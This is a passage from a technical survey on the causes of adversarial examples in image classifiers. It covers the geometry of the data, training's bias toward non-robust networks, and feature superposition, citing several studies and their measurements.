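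A class spread evenly through the cube would consist almost entirely of images of static. If the classifier is perfect, the nearby image belongs to another class, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions. For example, enlarging images by copying each pixel into a block adds dimensions but multiplies every distance between images by the same factor.

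*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as dimensions are added. If the regions for different classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. In an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions, one class occupies a small cap and the other occupies the rest of the sphere. A change of 0.1 can move any point in the cap into the other class. When both classes occupy small regions, a classifier can be quite robust.

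### Whether photographs meet these conditions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube natural images occupy. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, as well as AI-generated images sorted by the program that made them. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn).

For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. At a λ of 0.80, a class fills about 10^(−1067) of the cube, and U is so large that Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28. That is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise, which is about 23, so the theorem cannot explain why small perturbations work on images like these.

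The volumes are rough estimates. The researchers started with a seed dataset of only 300 photographs per class and expanded it to at least 30,000 with crops, rotations and similar changes. A box fitted to variants of so few photographs may be too small. A box around the whole seed dataset also had a λ of 2.31 at the highest resolution, so most of the shrinkage is common to these images rather than specific to one class. The researchers also did not measure how far apart the classes are, so they did not establish that a robust classifier exists.

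They also attacked 192 networks trained at different resolutions. The table shows the perturbation needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The perturbation sizes are calculated from the paper's mean squared errors, and "change per value" is the root mean square.

| Dataset | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 size, 64 × 64 | L2 size, 400 × 400 |
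|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Higher resolution made attacks harder to see, even though their total L2 size grew. To stay equally visible, the attacks would have had to grow by a factor of 6.25, but they grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They did not test whether the attacks transferred.

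### Fragile solutions that training prefers

Training may produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and gave an example that shows why.

Suppose there are 3,072 training inputs with 3,072 values each. Every input has one value of 55.4, in a different position, and zeros elsewhere. Half the inputs are labeled positive and half negative. One possible network has a hidden unit for each position that switches on only when the value there exceeds 27.7. No change shorter than 27.7 can reverse this network's classification of a training input.

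A second network has no thresholds, and its units respond in proportion to the values. It gives the same outputs on all the training inputs. But an attacker can reverse its answer on a positive input by raising each of the 1,536 values that count as negative by 0.07, a change with a total length of only 2.8.

Training favours solutions like the second because they need smaller weights. Once gradient flow has fitted every label, it moves towards solutions of the problem

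minimize |θ|² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

although it may stop at a solution that is not the best one. The thresholds of the first network count towards |θ|². If both networks divide their weights between the layers as economically as possible, |θ|² is about 55 times larger for the first.

The theorem covers training inputs of length √d that are nearly at right angles to each other. If there are m inputs and neither label is rare, a single perturbation, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from inputs of the other, fools every such solution on every training input. It points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/m). Fooling a robust network for the same data would require a perturbation whose length is proportional to √d.

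The proof requires fewer training inputs than the number of dimensions, d, but the effect also appeared in experiments with up to d^1.5 inputs. In those experiments, a single small perturbation fooled the network on at least 92% of the training inputs. Increasing the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Vardi and colleagues connect their result to transfer because the same perturbation works on every network trained on the same data, whatever its width or starting weights. It won't necessarily work on networks trained on disjoint subsets. The labels in their experiments were random, so the sums for two separate samples would point in unrelated directions, and the weakness would be specific to each sample. Fitting random labels is also overfitting in the strict sense, even though a robust network could fit them too.

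By contrast, Frei and colleagues' result predicts transfer between networks trained on disjoint subsets, because the cluster centres that determine their perturbation are the same for every subset. Their theorem also covers very large training sets. The network needs only slightly more training examples than there are clusters to classify new data accurately, but it is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

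This result gives a mechanism for the blind-spot explanation. In high dimensions, the perturbation moves an input much further in its direction than noise in the data normally would, so the perturbed input lies where the data distribution produces almost no examples. Networks trained on separate samples make the same mistake there because gradient flow combines the same cluster centres in every network.

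The proof applies only to networks with one hidden layer, but *Feature Averaging* also reports the related tendency to average features in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It suggests that more detailed supervision can make networks more robust, which is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' results for the detailed classes of CIFAR-100.

### Superposition

A network may also be fragile because of the way it stores information. Researchers who study networks' internal workings often treat each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network stores more features than that, so some of the directions overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j obtains

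aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other features. This sum is the interference. It is usually small because only a few features are active in any ordinary input. But an attacker can activate many features slightly. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, changing each by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the target by 1.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. They controlled superposition by changing how often features were active, since rare features are easier to pack together. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to disrupt, though vulnerability dipped where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and average interference was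 about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output using a small number of features. The approximation was more accurate for more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. PGD also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. These results are weaker evidence, because adversarial training may also make a network drop fragile patterns. The network would then have fewer features to store and fewer for an attacker to exploit, even if interference did not cause the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could explain transfer, but did not test this.

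In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did test transfer, and found that attacks transferred between seeds far more often when the features in the data were correlated. The task was to add up the evidence for each class and choose the class with the highest total, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer after any change. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks at each size they tried produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps (cosine 0.92 to 0.97).

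Without correlations in the data, the weakness that superposition causes therefore differs between training runs. If correlations fix the arrangement of features, networks trained on disjoint subsets of the data should share that arrangement, because both subsets contain the same correlations. Superposition would then explain how models come to share blind spots. Stevinson and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds, so they did not directly test the prediction for separate samples.

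They also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final classification. For CIFAR-10, they measured how well class overlaps in that layer predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The pattern of overlaps was similar across seeds, and related classes such as cats and dogs tended to be close together.

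Stronger weight decay had a similar effect in a network without a narrow layer. Increasing it twentyfold reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting, can therefore increase interference, though the correlation does not measure how easy the network is to fool. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. Their CIFAR-10 networks with ten dimensions, one for each class, could still be fooled, even though overlaps in that layer explained little about the attacks.
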